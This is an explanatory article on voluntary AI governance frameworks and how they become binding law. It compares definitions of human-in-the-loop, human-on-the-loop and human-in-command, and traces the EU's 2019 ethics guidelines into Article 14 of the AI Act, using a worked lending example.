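# Voluntary AI governance frameworks: how they define human oversight and how far they shape laws and court decisions

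## What voluntary frameworks are and how they can become binding

A voluntary AI governance framework is a published text that describes how organisations should build or use artificial intelligence (AI) but is not legally enforceable by itself. International bodies, governments, standards bodies and companies have issued hundreds of them, most since 2017. Many call for human oversight, meaning arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system. They differ on how closely people must monitor the system.

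Some of these texts later acquire legal force, for instance when a parliament copies a passage into a statute or a judge uses a standard to decide whether a company was careless. Others stay voluntary, and some disappear.

### Soft law and hard law

Lawyers call voluntary frameworks soft law. These texts set out expected conduct, but ignoring them carries no legal penalty by itself. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and ratified treaties, which create legal obligations.

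The line between voluntary and binding rules is less clear than the names suggest. Scholars of international relations rate a rule by its obligation (whether it legally binds anyone), precision (how exactly it specifies conduct) and delegation (whether a court or other third party can interpret and apply it). A tax statute scores high on all three. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it, but it scores lower on precision. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) point out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that the convention's obligations are principles that each state carries out through its own law, with a choice about how to treat the private sector.

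A text that imposes no legal obligation can still have consequences for those who ignore it. In 2026 the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued a guidance note covering AI to the institutions it licenses. The note is soft law in form, but an institution that ignores it risks losing its licence, according to an expert review in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

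Intergovernmental bodies write soft law mainly for states. The best-known AI texts are the 2019 principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. The OECD principles now have 47 adherents. Expert groups write for the public body that appointed them, as the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group did with its 2019 ethics guidelines. Standards bodies produce more procedural documents. ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards organisations, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a risk-management framework for AI. Companies also write rules for themselves. In frontier safety frameworks, for example, developers of the most capable models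 describe how they will assess and limit severe risks.

In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University report 634 AI soft-law programmes up to the end of 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019. The public sector created 36% of the programmes, so soft law is not just industry regulating itself. According to *Soft law 2.0*, a companion post on the same database, more than half were recommendations or strategies, a quarter were statements of principles, and only 60 were standards. The count stops before the boom in generative AI, so today's total must be much higher.

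### Five routes to legal effect

A framework acquires legal force only when someone with legal power does something with it. There are five common routes.

A legislature can make a voluntary framework's wording binding by copying it into a statute. Darapaneni and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. If the OECD later revises its definition, the Act keeps the old one until the EU amends it.

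A legislature can also leave the framework where it is and refer to it in a statute. The consequences depend on the job that the reference does, as the US examples in Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* show:

- **Duty.** Colorado's 2024 AI Act, in its original form, required deployers (the organisations that use an AI system, where developers are those that build it) to run a risk-management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised one. A state working group later struck the reference from its proposed revision.
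- **Defence.** Texas forces nobody to follow a framework, but gives those who do an affirmative defence: a defendant who proves the necessary facts defeats the claim even where it broke the law.
- **Presumption.** Under a bill in Washington State, a company that follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would count as complying with the statute.

A safe harbour is any legal rule that protects those who follow a named practice, so a defence or a presumption can serve as one. EU law has its own version, the presumption of conformity, but only harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal carry it. Schwab and colleagues explain that the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models does not carry this presumption, although a developer may rely on the code when arguing that it complies with the law.

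Laws on disclosure and deception can turn a published promise into an enforceable one. US consumer-protection law forbids deceptive business practices, so a company that advertises a safeguard but doesn't use it can face a claim for misleading its customers, even if no law required the safeguard. Disclosure statutes push companies to make such statements. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires developers to disclose whether and how far they incorporate national and international standards.

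Buyers can apply a framework to suppliers through a contract or a purchasing rule. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, for example, uses check sheets in the procurement process that call for testing before release and again after a major model update. The guideline creates no legally enforceable duty, so only suppliers that want the government's business have to comply.

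Finally, a court can admit a framework as evidence. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant met the standard of care, which is the level of caution expected of a reasonable person or company. A voluntary standard can help show what that level is. In a 2012 suit against a cruise line, a federal court in Florida held that advisory guidelines are admissible on this question but not conclusive. Fryc describes AI frameworks as already turning into de facto legal requirements. That claim looks premature, because the negligence rulings cited for it date from 2000 and 2012 and did not involve AI.

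A voluntary framework can gain legal weight in several ways. In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, Liu (2026) traces how this happened to NIST's voluntary 2014 Cybersecurity Framework, which is separate from its later AI framework. In 2016 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions, without any new law. The next year an executive order and a budget-office memo gave agencies 90 days to report on how they were implementing it, and an agency that did badly risked its IT budget. The framework then spread to the private sector through government contracts. Legislatures in Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and elsewhere later offered an affirmative defence against data-breach lawsuits to organisations whose security programmes follow a standard of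 this kind. The framework is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure as a whole.

### Why governments and companies choose soft law

Any organisation can quickly start or amend a soft law programme and apply it across borders, whereas an AI bill may be out of date before it leaves committee. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) also describes a "technical deficit", in which legislatures and regulators struggle to translate legal requirements into technical ones fast enough. The companies and professional bodies that write voluntary standards have much of the missing expertise.

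Often, though, binding rules aren't an option. States that cannot agree on a treaty can usually agree on principles, which are easier to negotiate, intrude less on sovereignty and leave room to learn while the technology is uncertain. Binding laws can also stall within countries. When Canada's AI bill stalled, the government fell back on instruments that included a voluntary code of conduct, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026). In the US Congress, a 2024 bill that would mandate risk reviews of AI before deployment had not received a floor vote by September 2026.

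Companies also sometimes adopt soft law to keep hard law away. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video-game publishers, who created their own rating system to avoid government interference. Governments can have a similar motive. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that soft law provides a venue where "a state that will not legislate can appear to govern". It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a given text is a first step toward binding law or a substitute for it. In June 2026, the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 invited developers to submit unreleased frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Liu regards the order as a good start but thinks it would be a mistake to stop there. The order, however, expressly forbids mandatory licensing.

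Even supporters of soft law tend to recommend it without much enthusiasm. Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a "second-best" approach that will fill most of the gap until legislation arrives. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, use the same phrase more confidently, arguing that voluntary standards from open processes with many participants are the most promising option when ideal governance is out of reach.

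The main objection to soft law is that it carries no penalty and that the public has little control over who writes it. Only about 30% of the 634 programmes publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Schwab and colleagues interviewed a Canadian expert who said that the country's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. Critics call frameworks that exist mostly for show "ethics-washing".

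Hadfield and Clark identify a "democratic deficit" alongside the technical one. Decisions about how to build and deploy AI involve value judgments, and heavy reliance on industry standards leaves those judgments to unelected people. Giving a framework legal force partly answers the complaint about penalties but strengthens the complaint about democracy, because a committee's text may then determine who pays damages. *Private Standards as Liability Shields* recommends that US states regulate AI through private standards in roughly this way. A legislature can keep some control by deciding which standards count. A New York bill would let the state's attorney general designate them, but Fryc notes that most comparable bills leave open which standards count.

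### How much AI governance is still soft

Schwab and colleagues give the best recent measure. They examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier model developers, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya, and coded individual provisions instead of whole documents. They looked for provisions on systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions (with the monitoring around them) and serious incident reporting. By 30 July 2026 they had found 382 provisions, of which 85 (22%) were binding.

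The EU and Brazil together account for more than half of those 85. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, although two of them, France and Germany, are subject to EU law. Provisions on evaluation are binding even less often, at six out of 136. Wording is a bad guide to legal force, since most of the 94 provisions that contain a "must" are not hard law.

The 22% covers only general-purpose AI in jurisdictions that the team deliberately selected, and it leaves out the United States and China, so it is not a global figure. The other 297 provisions are not all soft law in the strict sense, because they include national strategies and unpassed bills. The team also excluded companies' voluntary pledges; including them would have lowered the binding share. The team coded what the documents require, not how people respond to them. In Japan, for example, which has no hard law in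 the sample, an interviewee said that those who receive a ministry's guidance understand it to mean "obey".

### Telling influence from coincidence

When a law resembles an earlier framework, it is tempting to credit the framework. Four tests help to check.

Shared wording is good evidence that a law drew on a voluntary framework when the phrase is distinctive, such as a definition several clauses long, but weak evidence when the shared words are "transparency" or "accountability", which appear in dozens of texts. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to the expert group's 2019 guidelines. That may well be right, but similarities this general could also have come from several other texts.

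An express citation is firmer evidence of influence because it proves that the drafters knew the framework, though not that it changed what they wrote. Schwab and colleagues found that 36 of their 101 instruments name another instrument in the set. They treat this as a minimum, because one text can shape another without being mentioned in it. Only a minority of those references link texts of different legal rank, and in almost all of these, guidance, a code or a strategy cites a statute. Laws that openly cite soft law are therefore probably rare in these jurisdictions.

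Dates can rule out a framework's influence on an earlier rule, but they cannot establish much more because so many frameworks were in circulation by 2019.

The hardest test is whether the rule would probably have existed without the framework. Older laws with the same requirement, or a political demand that predates the framework, suggest that it would. Often the framework accounts for only part of a rule. Ohio, for example, could have protected companies from data-breach suits by pointing to another security standard, in which case NIST's framework shaped the content of the defence but had little to do with its existence.

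All four tests share the weakness of starting from a law that exists. Anyone who works backwards from statutes will find voluntary precursors for many of them but miss the frameworks that never led to a law, so soft law will look far more powerful than it is. The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights is one of those missed frameworks. It began in 2012 as a voluntary code, and the president publicly said he wanted Congress to enact it. Industry criticized the 2015 draft bill as a barrier to innovation, while advocacy groups said it was full of loopholes. No member of Congress ever introduced it. Liu compares this with the Cybersecurity Framework and attributes the difference to the government's leverage. It could audit its own agencies and set terms for its contractors, but it had no similar power over Facebook or Google. Two cases are too few to establish this as a rule,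 especially since privacy was also the more divisive subject, which may help explain the difference.

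## Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command

Frameworks that call for human oversight often use one of three terms for it. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. Human-on-the-loop means that people intervene in the system's design and monitor it while it runs, without handling each decision. Human-in-command means that people oversee the system's overall activity and effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

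These meanings come from the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group wrote after a consultation on its first draft drew more than 500 comments. The guidelines list human agency and oversight first among seven requirements. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) still treat the three as key models of oversight and propose a framework for choosing among them according to risk.

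### What the 2019 definitions mean

The expert group defined human-in-the-loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". A decision cycle is one pass from input to outcome, such as one loan application or one medical scan. The person handling that case can intervene, but only to change or block its outcome. Because the definition requires only the capability to intervene, it covers an official who could step in but never does.

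The group also said that human intervention in every decision is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. For instance, an emergency braking system has to act before any person could approve the decision, and a spam filter would be useless if someone had to approve each message.

Human-on-the-loop combines "human intervention during the design cycle of the system" with monitoring while it operates. Designers and engineers intervene when they choose the training data, set the threshold for a refusal or decide which cases should go to staff. Supervisors then monitor the results. The definition does not explicitly include a power for supervisors to stop the system while it runs, although later users of the term often assume one.

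Human-in-command is "the capability to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and the power "to decide when and how to use the system" in a given case. The definition doesn't specify who holds this power, but in practice it would usually have to be someone senior, such as a company's directors or a hospital's management, because junior staff can rarely cancel a system. Whoever holds the power can act before the organisation adopts the system and at any time afterwards. They can, for example, choose not to use it, decide how much discretion staff have, or make sure that someone can override its decisions.

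Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop describe a person's position in the process, while human-in-command concerns who decides whether to have that process at all. An organisation can combine human-in-command with either of the other two.

The law firm Kramer Levin instead reads the three as "different degrees of oversight", which suggests a ranking with human-in-command at the top. The expert group partly encouraged this reading, since it asked for more testing and stricter governance wherever people can exercise less oversight. But the three are hard to rank because they give people control over different decisions. For example, a loan officer can overturn any refusal but has no say in whether the bank keeps the model, while a director can scrap the model but may never see an application. The Commission's summary lists the three approaches side by side, without specifying whether an organisation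 needs one or all.

### An illustration: a lender with 2,000 applications a day

In the fullest form of human-in-the-loop oversight, a person looks at every case. Suppose a lender uses an AI system to approve or refuse 2,000 applications a day. If a person spends six minutes on each one, the reviews take 200 hours a day, which requires 25 full-time reviewers working eight hours each.

The reviewers can catch mistakes that show in a single file. If the system has read an income of 42,000 as 4,200, a reviewer who opens the payslip will notice and can approve the loan before the applicant hears anything. Reviewers are much worse at noticing patterns. Each sees 80 applications a day, and if the system refuses people from one district slightly too often, every refusal may look defensible by itself. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they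 should question it, so 2,000 reviews may amount to far fewer independent judgments.

Human-on-the-loop oversight takes much less staff time. Staff who review a random 5% of decisions check 100 applications a day, which takes 10 hours, a little more than one full-time job. However, any given mistake has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample, and when staff do find one, the applicant may already have received the decision. Recurring faults are easier to catch. If the same fault affects 2% of applications, or 40 a day, the sample will include at least one of them on about 87% of days. The monitors can also use a spreadsheet to compare refusal rates between districts across all 2,000 applications, without reviewing individual cases, and then have the engineers change the model.

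How much they find depends on what the lender measures. The lender learns from defaults which loans it should have refused, though only months later. It has no comparable way to learn which applicants it should have approved, because those it rejected never had a chance to repay. A lender that monitors only its losses will therefore correct a model that is too generous but not one that is unfairly strict.

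Human-in-command adds the power to withdraw the system, or to exclude a class of applicants from automated decisions. Suppose the directors learn that the engineers trained the model mostly on salaried employees, and that it does badly with self-employed people, whose incomes fluctuate. Reviewers could keep correcting the mistaken refusals one by one, but the directors can send every application from a self-employed person to staff. However, the directors do not read the files themselves, so they rely on others to report errors to them.

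The lender can use all three arrangements at once. If self-employed people, the riskiest group, make up 10% of applicants, staff can decide all 200 of their daily cases in 20 hours. Staff monitor the other 1,800 cases by reviewing a 5% sample, which takes another nine hours. Review then takes about 29 hours a day, instead of the 200 needed for staff to decide every case, and directors can change how cases are split between the two groups.

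### From missile control to ethics guidelines

The "loop" in these phrases was originally an engineer's control loop, in which a machine's output feeds back into its next action. Anderson and Fort traced the terms in *Human Where?* (2022) by searching the Internet Archive and Google Scholar by hand. The earliest clear use of "human in the loop" they found in print is in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory, though engineers had probably used something like it in conversation since the 1940s.

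Early work on the human in the loop concerned precision and stability in missile fire control, and it treated the operator as a component whose behaviour was hard to express in equations. Birmingham and Taylor observed in 1954 that people adapt to a badly designed system, which helps the designer but makes the operator harder to model mathematically. They wanted the operator's task to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier", and Birmingham preferred a mechanical part wherever one would do. Birmingham and Taylor used the term human in the loop for the operator as a component, and they regarded monitoring the system for safety as a separate role that a person might also have.

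The phrase then gained new meanings while keeping the old ones. By 1988 it could refer to a simulation in which people act in real time, and by 1993 machine-learning researchers were using it for people who train an algorithm. Some authors in the 1990s applied it to any human involvement. Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme, listed the opposite phrase, "man out of the loop", among the catchphrases of 1963 and thought the issue often came down to semantics.

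The phrase "human on the loop" is newer than "human in the loop". The earliest example Anderson and Fort give, from 2000, concerns touch-feedback devices for exploring virtual museum objects, where "on" did not refer to supervision. By 2011, researchers working on drone missions were using the phrase for a person who monitors the planning software, and soon afterwards others in the field used it for people who actively guide such software.

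Human-in-command is the newest of the terms. Leaving aside the armed forces, where it refers to people commanding people, Anderson and Fort credit the 2019 guidelines with coining or borrowing it. The guidelines more likely borrowed it, since Anderson and Fort also found online uses from 2017, when the phrase already appeared in European debates about AI at work.

Anderson and Fort object to this family of terms as a basis for ethics. They argue that it mixes two incompatible pictures of the human, as a component that engineers remove as soon as a machine can do the job and as an overseer who controls the system from outside. They write that using terms with this history means measuring people by how dispensable they are. The 2019 definitions kept only the overseer, and Anderson and Fort think this avoids the harder question of whether it is ethical to treat a person as part of an automated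 system at all.

They also find human-in-command (HIC) too general to be practical. An engineer can do little with an instruction to design a system "according to HIC", and where AI runs through a whole production line, switching it off is not a suitable response to most faults. Relying on the off switch gives "a false sense of security".

The component problem is real, because a reviewer with six minutes per file and 80 files a day is in the loop but works much like a component of the machine. The charge of contradiction is less convincing, because a phrase need not keep the meaning missile engineers gave it, and the expert group was at least clear about which role it meant.

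Anderson and Fort's replacement scale instead measures how fully people take part in making a technology, rating them from 1 to 3 on inclusion, guidance and persistence. A safety driver who can only press a red button to stop a self-driving car gets the lowest mark for both inclusion and guidance, even though Anderson and Fort accept that this driver counts as "in command" under the 2019 definition. Those marks may be a fair description of the driver's job, but it matters more to a pedestrian in front of the car that the driver is paying attention and the button works.

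### Conflicting uses

Writers use these terms differently, so it helps to check what each one means in a given policy or contract. The sharpest conflict is over human-in-command. Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues (2023), in *Human agency and oversight*, a white paper from the testing company SGS and the research centre Know-Center, equate it with "human autonomy", in which a person takes an active part in all of the system's decisions. Their examples include operating a calculator and translating a particular text with an app. Under the expert group's 2019 definition, by contrast, the people in command need not take part in any individual decision. For the lender, the white paper's definition would mean at least 200 hours of work a day, while the expert group's adds no case reviews by itself.

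One page later, Kopeinik and colleagues describe human-in-command as supervising the system's operation and deployment, which is close to the 2019 definition. Their summary uses "human-in-control" instead of "human-in-command". They concede that writers have defined these terms vaguely and used them inconsistently, citing Anderson and Fort.

Their definition of human-in-the-loop is also wider than the expert group's, because it includes people who label training data. Under that definition, the lender could claim to have humans in the loop if its staff had once labelled old applications, even though nobody looks at the new ones.

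Small changes of wording can greatly change how much oversight human-in-the-loop requires. The law firm Pinsent Masons attributes to the expert group a version with intervention "at every stage of the AI lifecycle". A lifecycle has a handful of stages, from design to retirement, while the lender's system goes through 2,000 decision cycles a day. A few sign-offs could therefore satisfy this version without anyone reviewing a single application. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* is too strict, because it has a person approve each decision before anyone acts on it, while the expert group required only the ability to intervene.

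| | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Human-in-command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 guidelines | Can intervene in every decision | Intervenes in the design and monitors operation | Oversees overall activity and effects; decides when and how to use the system |
| Kopeinik and colleagues | Takes part in the system's learning or decision-making | Monitors from outside and steps in if the system fails or probably will | Takes part in all decisions; elsewhere, supervises operation and deployment |
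| Pinsent Masons | Intervenes at every stage of the lifecycle | As in the guidelines | As in the guidelines |
| AI Forum New Zealand | Approves each decision before it takes effect | Monitors behaviour and outputs in real time | Shapes how people use and evaluate the system over time |

Other variants exist, such as Singapore's "human-over-the-loop". A drafter who wants a particular safeguard would do better to specify who may change which decisions, and by when, than to rely on any of these labels.

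### Oversight in Microsoft's and Google's principles

Microsoft and Google both promise human oversight, but neither builds the promise on these three terms.

Google stated in its earlier principles that its AI technologies would be "subject to appropriate human direction and control". The current version, Google's *AI Principles*, commits the company to "implementing appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. ConductAtlas' *Google AI Principles*, which tracks the text, recorded this wording as live on 24 September 2026.

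Google arguably promises less in the new sentence, although it is longer. It describes processes that Google will have in place, whereas the old sentence required that people direct and control the technology. Both depend on the word "appropriate", and any of the lender's arrangements could pass as appropriate oversight. In a February report, Google (2026) adds that its governance combines human expertise and user feedback with automated systems, so software does some of the risk management.

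Microsoft's general principles include an open question about how to create oversight "so that humans can be accountable and in control". Its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook for the teams that build its systems, is more detailed. According to Microsoft's announcement, the Standard breaks the broad principle of accountability into parts such as impact assessments, data governance and human oversight. Version 2, from 2022, was still the public version in May 2026, according to *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2*, a guide for financial firms that use the company's AI services.

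Under the Standard, a team must complete an impact assessment early on, typically when it defines the product, and secure the required approvals before development starts. It must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. Under the oversight goal, teams name the people responsible for overseeing a system and make sure they know when and how to override it. Microsoft comes close to human-in-command without using the term, since reviewers who can withhold approval have some power over whether a system goes ahead. However, that power belongs to Microsoft as the developer, and a hospital or bank that buys the system must still decide for itself whether to use it.

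Microsoft's version is easier to check than Google's. An auditor with access to the files could find out whether an assessment exists, who approved it and when the team last revised it, but would struggle to show that Google's oversight was not "appropriate". The difference also matters under consumer-protection law, because few actions would clearly break a vague promise.

### Definitions from the standards bodies

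The ISO/IEC (2022) vocabulary standard uses the word "oversight" to define other terms. It defines an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight, while an automated system functions without human intervention under specified conditions. By these definitions, the lender's model is automated but not autonomous, even if nobody ever reviews its decisions. Kopeinik and colleagues would call the same arrangement "complete autonomy".

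ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes what a machine needs before anyone can oversee it. A system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller, and if it can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The lender would meet both conditions with a dashboard of refusal rates and a switch that sends applications to staff, even if nobody watched the dashboard. ISO/IEC defines the controller as an "authorized human or another external agent", so it doesn't have to be human. The document therefore treats controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight and not as oversight itself.

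The same specification covers the handover of control, which the 2019 definitions leave out. A person who takes over from an AI system needs time and may be unsure what the system was doing. Anderson and Fort cite a 2008 study of ship navigation, which noted that people who retake control from a fully automated system have lost their awareness of the situation. A supervisor on the loop faces the same difficulty whenever they switch from watching to acting.

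ISO/IEC's draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which extends the controllability specification, defines human oversight as "human control and monitoring of AI systems". It reached the enquiry stage in November 2025, was open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026, and appears still to be a draft. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) instead bases its definition on people's "active involvement", so official bodies have not settled on one meaning either.

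The most detailed of the current texts is Part 3 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard that is meant to support the AI Act, including its Article 14 on human oversight. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The drafters sort oversight measures by their timing instead of by a person's position relative to a loop:

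- **Retrospective review.** The lender's staff check a sample of yesterday's decisions.
- **Alert-triggered intervention.** The system flags an unusual application and a person steps in.
- **Continuous monitoring.** Someone watches the refusal rates as they change.

The draft then sets requirements for four functions that let the people in charge of oversight disregard an output, override it, reverse it or move the system to a safe state. Separate clauses cover reaction times, overloaded staff, tests for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically impossible. Those details determine whether 25 reviewers with six minutes per file can do their job. Human-in-command has no counterpart among the three categories of measures, which all assume that an organisation has already decided to use the system.

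## The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and Article 14 of the AI Act

The expert group published its voluntary guidelines in April 2019. Five years later the EU adopted the AI Act, whose Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The article omits the guidelines' terms human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command but keeps several of the ideas behind them, sometimes in similar words. Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 until December 2027 at the earliest, partly because the technical standards meant to support the Act are late.

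### How the expert group wrote the guidelines

In April 2018 the European Commission published an AI strategy that included an "adequate ethical and legal framework", and in June it set up the expert group. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the Commission chose 52 experts from 28 countries. They came from universities, companies and organisations representing groups such as workers and consumers. Many lists of AI principles already existed, and the group wanted guidelines practical enough that following them would not become "an empty PR-exercise".

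The group released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. Two of the draft's ten requirements concerned human control: "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)" and "Respect for Human Autonomy". The draft was explicitly not legally binding, and the group wrote that it did not intend the guidelines to replace or deter regulation.

The public had six weeks to comment on the draft. Respondents disagreed about whether the guidelines should cover artificial general intelligence and machines that act as moral agents, and about whether the draft was too negative or too optimistic about AI. According to Smuha, the experts disagreed among themselves on the same points. The final version of 8 April 2019 has seven requirements instead of the draft's ten and puts human agency and oversight under a single heading.

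### The 2020 assessment list

The guidelines included a list of questions for organisations to check their own systems. Organisations tested the list from June to December 2019, and the group collected feedback through questionnaires, an online forum and fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The group published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), in July 2020.

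Under human oversight, an organisation first records whether its system is self-learning or autonomous, and whether a human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-in-command oversees it. It can tick as many boxes as apply, so the group evidently expected some organisations to combine the three. Four questions follow:

- Have the people who oversee the system had specific training in how to do so?
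- Are there ways to detect and respond to harmful effects on users or on the people the system affects?
- Is there a "stop button", or another procedure to abort an operation safely?
- If the system is self-learning or autonomous, has the organisation taken specific oversight measures because of that?

A separate part of the list, on human autonomy, includes a question about whether the organisation has procedures to keep users from relying too much on the system.

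A careful team could learn a lot from these questions, but a team could also answer yes to all of them in a few minutes without much thought. A lender with a stop button and a half-day training course would pass, even if its reviewers never overturned a decision. Organisations may choose which parts of the list to use, and the group's members do not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements.

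### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification and scoring people's creditworthiness, so the lender with 2,000 applications a day would be using a high-risk system. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Most of the article's duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text, in five paragraphs, as it stood on 27 July 2026.

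Article 14(1) requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must include appropriate interface tools, because a reviewer who sees only the word "refuse" has little information for assessing the decision.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from the system's intended use and from any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, so a provider can't use it to excuse a badly trained model.

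Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the lender, a built-in measure might be a lock that holds back every refusal until someone has opened the file. The deployer's measure might be to check a 5% sample each day. In both cases the provider identifies the measure before it sells the system, so it has considerable influence over how the bank will supervise its lending.

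Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

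The provider complies by making these things possible, but it cannot control whether anyone does them. This matters most for automation bias, because a reviewer can be aware of the tendency and still accept every recommendation.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This goes further than the 2019 definition of human-in-the-loop, which required only that a person could intervene.

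The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most obvious users of such systems, so the rule may mainly protect people from private companies and other public bodies.

### The deployer's duty to assign competent people

Overseers usually work for the deployer, which must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The requirement for authority is useful because the oversight questions in the 2020 assessment list mention only training. A junior employee who needs a manager's signature to overturn a refusal may be well trained but arguably lacks the authority to oversee the system.

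Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act covers, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Otherwise they may organise their staff as they like.

A financial institution that complies with the internal-governance rules in EU financial law is treated as fulfilling the monitoring duty. If the lender is such an institution, its regulators will judge its monitoring largely by financial rules not written with AI in mind, but it must still assign competent reviewers.

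For police searches of recorded footage, Article 26 partly makes up for the exception in Article 14. Law enforcement authorities may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a system used for these searches. The article does not specify how many people must check the output.

### What the Act kept from the guidelines

| | Guidelines and assessment list | Articles 14 and 26 |
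|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Systems covered | All AI systems | High-risk systems |
| Models of oversight | Three named models, which organisations can combine | No named models; measures in proportion to risk, autonomy and context |
| Overseers | A question about training | Competence, training, authority and support |
| Over-reliance | A question about procedures to prevent it | Overseers must be able to remain aware of it |
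| Override | Part of human-in-command | An ability that overseers must have |
| Stopping the system | A question about a "stop button" or procedure | A "stop" button or similar procedure that leads to a safe state |
| Human check of every case | Not required | Only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions |

Some of Article 14's wording is close enough to the guidelines to suggest borrowing. The expert group's definition of human-in-command includes the power to decide not to use a system "in a particular situation" and the ability to override its decisions. Article 14 combines the same two powers in a single point and uses almost the same phrase. The stop button is weaker evidence of borrowing, because factories had emergency stops long before AI guidelines existed. On over-reliance, the binding text is milder than the voluntary one, since it asks for awareness, which is easier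 to provide than the working procedure the guidelines ask for.

Articles 14 and 26 use none of the three names but keep parts of each model. As under human-in-command, the overseer may refuse to use the system in a given case, but neither article requires anyone to consider the system's wider economic and social effects, which the 2019 definition included. Human-on-the-loop survives as the duty to monitor, and human-in-the-loop in its strict form applies only to biometric matches. Dropping the names was probably wise, because writers use them in conflicting ways and a court can apply "override or reverse the output" more easily than it can decide who is in command.

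Not all of the seven requirements in the guidelines became law for high-risk systems. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, lists the binding requirements as risk management, data quality and governance, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Four of the guidelines' seven have a clear counterpart on that list: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, data governance, and transparency. (The guidelines paired data governance with privacy, which EU data-protection law already covered.) Two others became binding only in part. The Act addresses fairness mainly through duties to detect and correct bias in data, and accountability through record-keeping and checks before sale. Societal and environmental well-being has no counterpart on the list.

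The Act acknowledges the guidelines in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it but create no duties themselves. According to the European Commission's *Recital 7* page, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. The *Recital 27* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu refers to the guidelines' seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". The guidelines themselves called them "requirements" and used "principles" for four more abstract values, such as fairness and the prevention of harm. The EU apparently chose the softer word because it now had binding requirements of its own.

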